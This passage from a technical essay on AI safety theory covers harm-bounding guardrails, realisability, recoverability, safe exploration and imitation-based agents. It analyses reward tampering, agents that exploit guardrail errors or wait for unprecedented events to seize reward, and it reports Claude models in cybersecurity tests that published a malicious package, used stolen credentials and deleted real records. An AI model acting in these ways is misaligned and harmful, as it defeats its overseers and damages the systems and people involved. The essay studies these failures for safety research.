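Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the assumption as "a sufficiently broad prior". The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the argument is circular, because checking that the class contains the truth in enough detail to predict harm requires checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve.

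The objection is partly right. The theories' good predictions so far can't confirm realisability. But someone can have grounds for believing that a class contains the true theory without knowing which one it is. In the bandit, the rules of the game are sufficient grounds. For the real world, the corresponding argument is that some computer program could simulate it, but this requires an enormous class and therefore an extremely small α.

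### The closest theory can be wrong about harm

Contrary to the forum post, Bengio and colleagues suggest a fallback for independent data when the true theory is not among those considered. They replace the true theory with the theory or theories closest to it in relative entropy, where the posterior concentrates under the conditions discussed earlier. The guardrail is then cautious only relative to the closest theory's estimate of harm, which may be far below the true risk.

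Suppose that 90% of a delivery robot's trips are on time, and that it injures someone on one trip in 1,000, independently of whether it is on time. It has two theories:

| | On time | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Theory A | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Theory B | 80% | 1 in 1,000 |

Theory A is exactly right about punctuality but underestimates the risk of injury by a factor of 1,000. Its relative entropy from the truth is about 0.006 per trip. This makes it closer to the truth than Theory B, which is exactly right about injuries but has a relative entropy of about 0.037 because of its error about punctuality.

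After 1,000 typical trips, with 900 on time and one injury, the odds in favour of A have grown by a factor of about 23 trillion. The injury multiplied the odds for B by 1,000, but fewer than 200 ordinary trips cancel that. If the theories started with equal weights, every practical guardrail uses A's estimate. A guardrail with a limit of one in 10,000 therefore allows trips with ten times that risk, and more data only increase the odds in favour of A.

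As with the robot's brakes, relative entropy gives little weight to errors about rare but serious events. The fallback is reasonable if theories with larger errors about ordinary events also tend to have larger errors about harm. The theorem does not ensure this, and there is no such fallback for data that are not independent.

### Tampering with the record of harm

The system learns about harm through some recording process, such as sensors or human reports. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in their definition of harm. Under the first, harm is an event that the process records when it happens, and under the second, harm is anything the process records as harm.

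As long as recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If someone tapes over a sensor, the data favour the second theory. Suppose that after an injury the first theory gives a record of "no harm" a probability of 1%, and the second gives it 99%. Each false record divides the first theory's relative weight by 99, and three such records divide it by nearly a million. The system would learn to predict the record very accurately while giving almost no weight to the theory that is right about injuries.

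However, if α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories until recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. This protection resembles the avoidance of unprecedented events, and it too ends after the first failure. From then on, the data no longer come from the theory whose estimates the guardrail needs, and the bound covers only the probability that the record will show harm.

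### Partial theories and imperfect estimates

A theory that explains everything the system observes would be too large to calculate with. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. Such bounds might also remove the need for any single theory to be right about the whole world. In the delivery example, a theory of injuries alone could be correct without predicting punctuality. Bengio and colleagues do not prove such a bound and list the idea among their open problems.

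They also leave open how to correct for errors in the calculations. Real systems would have to approximate the posterior, probably with neural networks, and approximating I^α is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.0001, and a program draws 1,000 theories at random according to their weights. It has only about a 10% chance of drawing the true one. Missing the true theory hardly affects an average over theories, but if that theory is the only one that predicts a disaster, the guardrail will probably miss the disaster.

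A guardrail's errors are more dangerous when the agent searches for good plans. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and the agent considers 100,000 harmful actions, about ten will pass. If the agent expects high rewards from these, it will choose one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) similarly argues that accurate prediction is not enough for safe planning. By its standard, a safe model must never rank one policy above another that is actually better. The paper also defines a more lenient standard and proves that, in discounted Markov decision processes, models meet it if the agent does not plan too far ahead.

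### LawZero's later work

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal by Bengio, Cohen and others, notes that the probability of harm is hard to estimate in extremely improbable situations. It equals the probability of the situation and harm occurring together, divided by the probability of the situation. If the situation's probability is zero, the result is undefined, and if it is one in a billion, an error of one in a billion can change the result completely. The proposal recommends caution in such situations, which are also where an agent is most likely to do something unprecedented.

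Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed later account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They still require the class to contain at least one correct model of the world. They defend this by allowing models in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, with a preference for short ones. This is the same defence as for a class of all programs, and it has the same drawback.

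Their guardrail uses a neural network's estimate of the posterior average rather than the most cautious plausible theory. It withholds an answer if releasing that answer would raise the estimated risk too much compared with saying nothing. In the earlier committee example, it would use the average of 11% even if the member who put the risk at 30% were right.

Its safety theorem also has a different conclusion. It concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level even with the guardrail in place. This probability is at most

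C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof of this bound does not assume realisability, because it bounds the probability of harm under the ideal posterior, not the true probability. If the posterior concentrated on theory A in the delivery example, a predictor that allowed the robot's trips could count as safe, although the real risk was one in 1,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

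In practice, no one can calculate C or R either. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each would need the guardrail to make 10,000 errors. If each error had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single misunderstanding of what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The theorem does not assume independence, so R would have to include such cases, and the example gives little idea of how large R would then be.

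The 2026 design addresses some of the earlier open problems. It would separate facts from claims by storing a report as "the operator wrote that nobody was hurt" and treating whether anyone was hurt as a separate question. This helps with false reports, but direct measurements count as facts, so a taped-over sensor could still mislead the system. The design gives requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a complete algorithm.

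Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose safety margins to account for approximation error. If the network's estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior, and the limit is 1%, the guardrail should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.8%. If the error could be 2 points, no estimate would be low enough. Their argument for accuracy also allows large errors on rare questions, and an agent looking for loopholes would seek out those questions. The theorem does not cover these adversarial questions.

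A limit on each answer also does not by itself limit the risk from a whole deployment. The paper treats a limit on deployment risk as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. For a guardrail, an honest mistake about a dangerous action can be as harmful as a deceptive one, and the 2024 bound covers such mistakes only when the true theory is in the class.

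## Assuming that mistakes can be undone

The agents and guardrails described so far have to work in worlds with traps. Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid traps by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. The agent can then try everything, and the proof only has to add up the reward lost in doing so. Researchers state this assumption in several importantly different ways.

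### Ways of stating the assumption

Suppose a robot is in a building with two rooms, and at each step it can stay where it is or try the door. This is a communicating Markov decision process, which means that for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. In the strict sense, a process is ergodic only if every policy eventually reaches every state. This one is not, because a robot that always stays where it is never reaches the other room. Authors who call a process ergodic often mean only that it is communicating.

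Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this yes-or-no property with a number, the diameter D. For each pair of states, they take the smallest average number of steps in which any policy can get from the first to the second. D is the largest of these averages. If the door always opens, D is 1. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, D is 1,000. If the door locks behind the robot for good, D is infinite. With finitely many states, a process is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

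Other proofs divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. Kosoy points out that some of them have no real reset and only change the definition of regret. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the state its earlier behaviour led to. If the agent falls into a trap in episode 3, it has no regret from episode 4 onwards, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

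Recoverability, by contrast, concerns the value that the agent can regain, not the states it can return to.

| | Strictly ergodic | Finite diameter | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conveyor moves the robot between two rooms, whatever it does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot can use an unlocked door or stay put, and only one room gives rewards | No | Yes | Depends on discounting |
| A permanent scratch costs no reward | No | No | Yes |
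| One room has no exit and no rewards | No | No | No |

### What the diameter does in a regret bound

Jaksch and colleagues analyse an algorithm called UCRL2, which starts with only the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A. It picks the process with the highest achievable average reward among those that fit the data so far, and follows the best policy for that process. It picks again once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, UCRL2 is optimistic, since it treats a little-known action as good until it has enough data to rule that out.

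With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A T ln(T/δ))

The benchmark is the best possible long-run average reward. If the true process is among those that fit the data, UCRL2 picks one whose predicted average reward is at least about this high, so the regret comes mainly from the gap between predicted and actual reward. Much of that gap comes from errors in the transition probabilities, and the loss from such an error depends on how much better one state is than another.

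The proof uses the diameter, D, to limit how much better one room can be than another. Starting in the first room can be worth at most D points more than starting in the second, because an agent in the second room could walk to the first in at most D steps on average, miss at most D points on the way, and then do whatever it would have done there. If UCRL2 overestimates the chance of reaching the better room by 5 percentage points, the agent loses at most 0.05 × D points from the error, which is 1 point when D is 20 and 50 points when D is 1,000. With an infinite diameter, this argument puts no limit on the loss.

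With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 1.4 trillion steps. With a diameter of 200, it takes over 100 times as long. Upper bounds like this can be far higher than the actual loss, but some dependence on D is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a process in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). With 10 states and 10 actions, that is about 670 points over a million steps when D is 20, and 6,700 when D is 2,000. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) later presented an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any communicating process.

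### What recoverability does

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) let the environment depend on the whole history instead of a state. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a model at random and follows the best policy for it. They first prove that the agent's expected value approaches the best value still available from its current position. The proof assumes that the true environment is in a countable model class. It doesn't require recoverability, because an agent in a trap is only compared with the best it can still do there.

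Regret compares the agent with a policy that has behaved well from the start, so the proof also has to compare the agent's position with the one that policy would be in. Recoverability is the assumption that the difference between the best values available from these two positions tends to 0. This assumption and the first result together imply that the agent eventually does almost as well as the better policy.

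A lemma then uses the shortfall in value to bound the agent's regret in points. For example, if the shortfall stays below 0.01 from step 10,000 onwards and the agent plans a few hundred steps ahead, its regret over 10 million steps is at most about 110,000 points, or 1.1% of the maximum reward. But nobody knows when the shortfall becomes that small, so the theorem establishes that the average regret tends to 0 without giving a rate.

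With a constant discount factor, recoverability is a strong assumption. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, a second gives nothing, and walking between them takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the second room can obtain a value of at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, compared with 1 in the first room. This gap doesn't shrink over time, so the environment is not recoverable, even though its diameter is only 10.

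The problem disappears if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Leike and colleagues mention a discount function under which the agent's planning horizon grows roughly in proportion to the square root of its age. The ten lost steps then reduce the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 followed by nothing has a normalized value of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a reward of 0.4 at every step, which has a value of 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the agent has received 399 less total reward than it would have with the other option.

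### Keeping a way home

Designers can also require the agent to preserve its ability to recover, as Moldovan and Abbeel do in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible processes. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Its policy is safe at level 0.9 if there is one return policy that would then bring it home with probability at least 0.9 under the belief. They compare this to a novice who keeps a model helicopter low enough that it would still land safely if shut down.

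The agent needs a single return policy that doesn't depend on which process is the true one. If the way back is on the left in one process and on the right in another, each process has a way back, but the agent doesn't know which to take. Planning with the average of the processes also fails. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. On average each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that plans with the average expects to get through eventually, even though it has a 50% chance of never getting out.

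Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all cases. Their method therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. The method plans with the average process but subtracts a penalty at each step for disagreement among the possible processes. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all possible next states, of how far each state's probability is expected to fall below its average.

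For the door, the probability of getting through is 0 instead of ½ in one of the two cases, which contributes ¼. The probability of staying contributes another ¼, so the penalty is ½. If the probability of getting through is instead 0.7 in one case and 0.9 in the other, the penalty is 0.1, and the method counts one attempt as succeeding with probability 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Every policy that passes this test is safe under the belief, although some safe policies fail it. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods, which could get stuck.

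This approach no longer requires the whole environment to be reversible, but it does require a good belief. If no process in the belief contains a door that locks behind the robot, the robot may walk through such a door. Because the approach defines safety as being able to get home, it also counts a robot as safe if it injures a pedestrian and then drives home, unless the designers include the pedestrian's condition in the home state.

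### An agent that must try everything

Leike and colleagues needed recoverability for their regret bound but not for asymptotic optimality, a weaker standard that only compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied the consequences of this standard in environments with traps. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent's value to approach the best available value with probability 1 in every computable environment.

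They prove that if some recognisable kind of situation keeps occurring, such an agent will respond to it with every behaviour that a program can describe, infinitely often. Suppose that the agent pulled a lever five times and then never again. Now consider a second environment that matches the true one until the sixth pull and then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to become optimal there too. But while the agent leaves the lever alone, it observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it would never collect the rewards that are one pull away, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies if it stops after 5,000 pulls.

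The proof assumes that the value attainable in the true environment never gets close to 1, because an agent that already had nearly the maximum would have almost nothing to gain from the lever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this the No Heaven Assumption. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, try everything even when the assumption fails.

The best-case copy is the counterpart of the worst-case copy in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. No evidence can distinguish either copy from the true environment until someone pulls the lever. A pessimistic agent doesn't pull it because of the worst-case copy, while an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep pulling it because of the best-case copy.

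Suppose that some behaviour has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. It follows that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

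One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he worried he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

A Bayesian agent that simply maximises its expected reward is not asymptotically optimal and can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter, a safe action pays 0.5 per step, and another action has just failed at step 100. The agent now assigns a probability of only 1/103 to the other action ever paying. With γ = 0.9, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable.

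### When the model class is finite

An agent has to keep trying because there is a best-case copy for every possible number of pulls, but with finitely many models it can stop trying. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies an agent that knows its environment is one of N candidates, which can be of any kind and may contain traps.

The MERL algorithm finds the policy for which two of the remaining models' predictions of future reward differ most. If the difference is large, it follows that policy for a while and compares the reward with the predictions. It eliminates models whose total prediction error is too large. If the difference is small, it follows the best policy for one of the remaining models.

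With high probability, MERL is nearly optimal at all but a limited number of steps. Up to constants and logarithms, the limit is N / (x² (1 − γ)³), where N is the number of models, γ is the discount factor and x is the tolerated shortfall in total discounted reward. With 10 models, γ = 0.99 and a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 100, the formula gives 10 million steps.

The result extends to infinite classes that are compact, which here means roughly that for any desired accuracy, a finite set of models can approximate the whole class. For example, a coin's probability of heads can have infinitely many values, but 50 evenly spaced values are enough to come within 0.01 of any of them. The number of models in the finite set then replaces N in the bound.

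If the class is not compact, there is generally no finite bound. Suppose that ordinary work gives a reward of ½ per step, and that in model n pulling a lever gives nothing until the n-th pull, which brings a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that gives up after m pulls makes a mistake at every later step in model m + 1, while an agent that never gives up wastes almost n steps in model n, where n can be arbitrarily large.

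This conflicts with the safety theorems that rely on a rich model class. Cohen and Hutter obtain their worst-case copies by attaching event detectors to programs, and the same detectors can produce best-case copies. The rich model class that protects a pessimistic agent therefore rules out a uniform bound of this kind for an agent that aims to be optimal.

A finite class does not make MERL safe either, because MERL's bound has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. In the two-action trap, MERL tries an action that is fatal in one of the two environments, and all of its later steps still count as optimal.

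### A finite class and an advisor

Kosoy adds an advisor to the finite class and bounds regret measured from the start, in environments that may contain traps. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and known rewards. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing the environment and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the value available in the long run, and must take some long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

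The algorithm divides time into blocks and works as follows:

1. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis with probability equal to its current weight and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action in that state under one of them, the agent lets the advisor act.
3. It updates the weights using the new state and, after a deferral, the advisor's choice of action.
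4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η, then rescales the other weights.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check, or defers to the advisor if none does. In the two-action trap, neither action passes at first, so the agent defers once. The advisor's choice eliminates the false hypothesis, and the agent needs no more help.

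As long as the true hypothesis remains, the real advisor sometimes takes any action that passes the check, so the action cannot lead into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Kosoy's agent as taking only actions it has already seen the advisor take in the same state. The check is more permissive than that, because the remaining hypotheses can all imply that the advisor would sometimes take an action before the advisor has ever taken it.

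The agent may discard the true hypothesis. That hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/N, and by the martingale inequality used earlier, the probability that its weight ever falls below η is at most ηN. With 10 hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 1%.

The threshold also limits how often the agent needs help. Without it, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could force a deferral from which the agent would expect to learn almost nothing. Because the threshold ensures that any hypothesis that blocks an action has a weight of at least η, Kosoy can prove that each deferral yields an expected amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of deferrals is at most a constant times ln N / (ηε). For N = 10, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 23,000 times the constant. Raising η reduces the number of deferrals but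 makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis and enter a trap.

### How patient the agent must be

Mistakes that are not fatal still cost something. In Kosoy's bound, this cost depends on a number t̄, which is an average over the hypotheses. Such a mistake loses roughly t̄ steps of full reward at most. This number plays a similar part to the diameter, but it remains finite when there are traps. If γ is close enough to 1, the regret under each hypothesis is less than

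C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where

Ξ = [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, and regret is a loss of value on a scale from 0 to 1. C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate.

Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, with ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9. The product in the brackets is 10⁶ × 2.303 × 14 × 10, or about 3.2 × 10⁸, so Ξ is about 134. To bring the bound down to 0.1 × C, (1 − γ)^(1/4) must be 0.1/134, which makes 1 − γ about 3.1 × 10⁻¹³. The agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then about 3.2 × 10¹² steps, which would take about a century at 1,000 steps per second.

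The agent may learn to act well much sooner than that. But the theorem guarantees that the reward lost while learning is relatively small only if the agent values rewards trillions of steps ahead. Halving the regret requires a horizon 16 times as long, and doubling the number of hypotheses requires one about 83 times as long. With a million hypotheses, still far fewer than in a class of all programs, the horizon would be about 2 × 10⁴³ steps.

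The bound on deferrals looks better. With the same 10 hypotheses and horizon, the probability of more than 5.7 million deferrals is at most 0.2 × C. Over that horizon, 5.7 million deferrals would be fewer than two per million steps.

Kosoy's theorem replaces the assumption of ergodicity with a strict form of realisability, which requires one of the N hypotheses to be exactly right about both the environment and the advisor. Suppose the real advisor avoids a staircase because it is about to collapse. If every hypothesis wrongly implies that the advisor sometimes uses the staircase, the agent may use it without asking.

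### Simulations connected to the real world

In practice, developers often make mistakes reversible by using simulations, which they can restart when something goes wrong. Kosoy notes that a simulation may not capture all the intricacies of the physical world. In 2026, some tests failed for the simpler reason that they were connected to the internet.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Restarting such a test restores the simulated machines but nothing outside them.

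Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

These incidents were not necessarily traps. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. People can replace stolen passwords and restore records from backups, although they can't be sure of retrieving every copy of downloaded data. The incidents are clearer evidence that people can easily misjudge whether a test is reversible. One happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

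It is less clear that the models did harm because they believed the tests were simulated. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but the September assessment also attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly identified only about 1% as real.

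The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%, roughly the same share as before. When they added an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, it never used the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

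In another replay, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 2% or less. A 99% pessimistic agent that gave 5% weight to a model in which the target was real would have had to keep that model and consider what the upload would do to real systems. But Mythos 5 is not a Bayesian agent of this kind, and Anthropic found that its answers depended on how researchers phrased the question, so the 5% may not reflect anything that guided its actions.

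According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results imply for real systems, where the developers could not restart the test.

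## What must be known about the mentor

If designers can't be sure that their model class contains the true environment, they can instead have the agent learn what its mentor would do. The agent then needs no model of the world, because a safe mentor already takes the world's dangers into account when choosing actions. But the guarantees depend on what the designers know about the mentor.

### Imitation with the lowest plausible probabilities

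*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates its mentor in worlds that never restart. The agent weights a countable class of models of the mentor and updates the weights only when the mentor acts. It keeps the more credible models by the same rule as the I^α guardrail. It then picks each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent defers to the mentor with the remaining probability.

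Suppose the mentor takes a risky action 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and the agent considers both the true model of the mentor and a false one that gives each action a 50% probability. The agent takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is 10% for the risky action and 50% for the safe one, and defers to the mentor the remaining 40% of the time.

The main assumption is that the mentor's true policy is in the class. By the martingale argument used earlier, the agent then keeps the true policy forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior weight. As long as it does, it is never more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be. It therefore never takes an action that the mentor would never take, even in a world that no program could simulate.

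The guarantee is weaker for actions that the mentor rarely takes. In the example, the agent takes the risky action 10% of the time, and the mentor takes it in 10% of the deferrals, for a total of 14%. At each step, an action's probability can grow by a factor of up to 1 plus the probability of deferral, and these factors multiply across steps. If the deferral probabilities add up to 20 over the agent's lifetime, a disaster could be up to e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely as with the mentor alone.

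Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove an upper bound on the probability of such disasters, but it shrinks very slowly as the mentor becomes safer. Reducing the mentor's own risk from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ lowers the bound by a factor of about eight at most. The bound also requires the environment and the mentor to respond to an action the same way regardless of who took it.

In a simulation, the agent did far better than these limits suggest. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients, using four yes-or-no features such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. The agent starts with about half a million models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it deferred to the mentor about 487 times per run, and no client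 quit. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit would allow the agent to defer at every step for the first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

The simulated mentor was in the class by construction. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The agent may then take an action that the mentor never takes, just as Kosoy's agent might use the collapsing staircase.

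### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator is at best about as good as its mentor. To do better, developers of language models commonly train a base model to predict human text and then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for departing from the base model. They measure the distance by the relative entropy from the agent's behaviour to the base model's. If the base model would do something with probability p, an agent that always does it is ln(1/p) nats away. A total limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to reliably do something the base model would do about once in 22,000 times.

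Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. Suppose the mentor would never press a certain button, but the imitator has never observed the mentor near it and so assigns a 0.1% probability to the mentor pressing it. An agent that is certain to press the button is then only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but infinitely far from the mentor.

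Unprecedented events give the agent such opportunities regularly. The proof uses copies of models, much like the worst-case copies. For every model of the mentor, the imitator's class contains a copy that behaves identically until an event E first happens and then pursues nearly the maximum reward, so nothing the mentor does before E can distinguish the two. If the switch adds k bits to a program, the copies hold at least about 2⁻ᵏ of the imitator's weight. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward without restraint, while its total divergence from the imitator stays at or below about k bits. For k = 25, this limit is about 17 nats, however long the agent continues.

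This is dangerous if the best way to get reward is to seize control of it. The theorem applies even if the mentor would never do this and the true policy is in the class. This happens because averaging over models gives some probability to every simple behaviour that the evidence has not ruled out.

More data helps little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. One part of k is harder to assess because it depends on the probability that the imitator has assigned to the whole history so far. Describing that probability could take many bits, although the agent can sometimes shorten the description by aiming for slightly less reward.

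They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, and this score was the agent's reward.

With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the program scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, and after that the base model predicted more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

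Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people that model imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, so a low average distance per word does not prevent this behavior.

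The experiment supports only the claim that a simple behaviour can incur little penalty even when people would hardly ever behave that way. An unhelpful teacher is not a catastrophe, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event.

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's distance from the cautious imitator described earlier. Suppose three models of the mentor have weights of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and only the last predicts that the mentor will press the button. The average probability of pressing it is 0.1%, but the lowest is 0, so an agent that keeps all three models cannot press the button under any budget. As long as the mentor's true policy is among the kept models, an agent is at least as far from the cautious imitator as from the mentor, so the budget also limits its distance from the mentor. This guarantee therefore depends on realisability again.

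The kept models may also disagree so much that no action fits the budget, so the agent must ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a convincing argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

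### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is often too hard to compute. At each step in their 2024 model, the agent meets a situation described by n numerical features and either acts or defers to the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving to the end. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

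This is a demanding standard. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent takes a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving. Its average loss of 0.1% per step would be excellent by the usual measure, but its regret here is 63%. The agent must also learn only from what the mentor does, without ever observing the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

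The agent can still learn something about new situations because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor took some action in situation x′, then taking it in situation x is less safe than the mentor's own choice in x by at most

L × the distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying the earlier choice adds at most one percentage point of risk. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also reasonable for a 3.1 mm spot.

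Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Even under this assumption and with a perfectly safe mentor, the earlier result holds that an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. More precisely, if an algorithm defers at a rate that tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1 as the number of steps grows.

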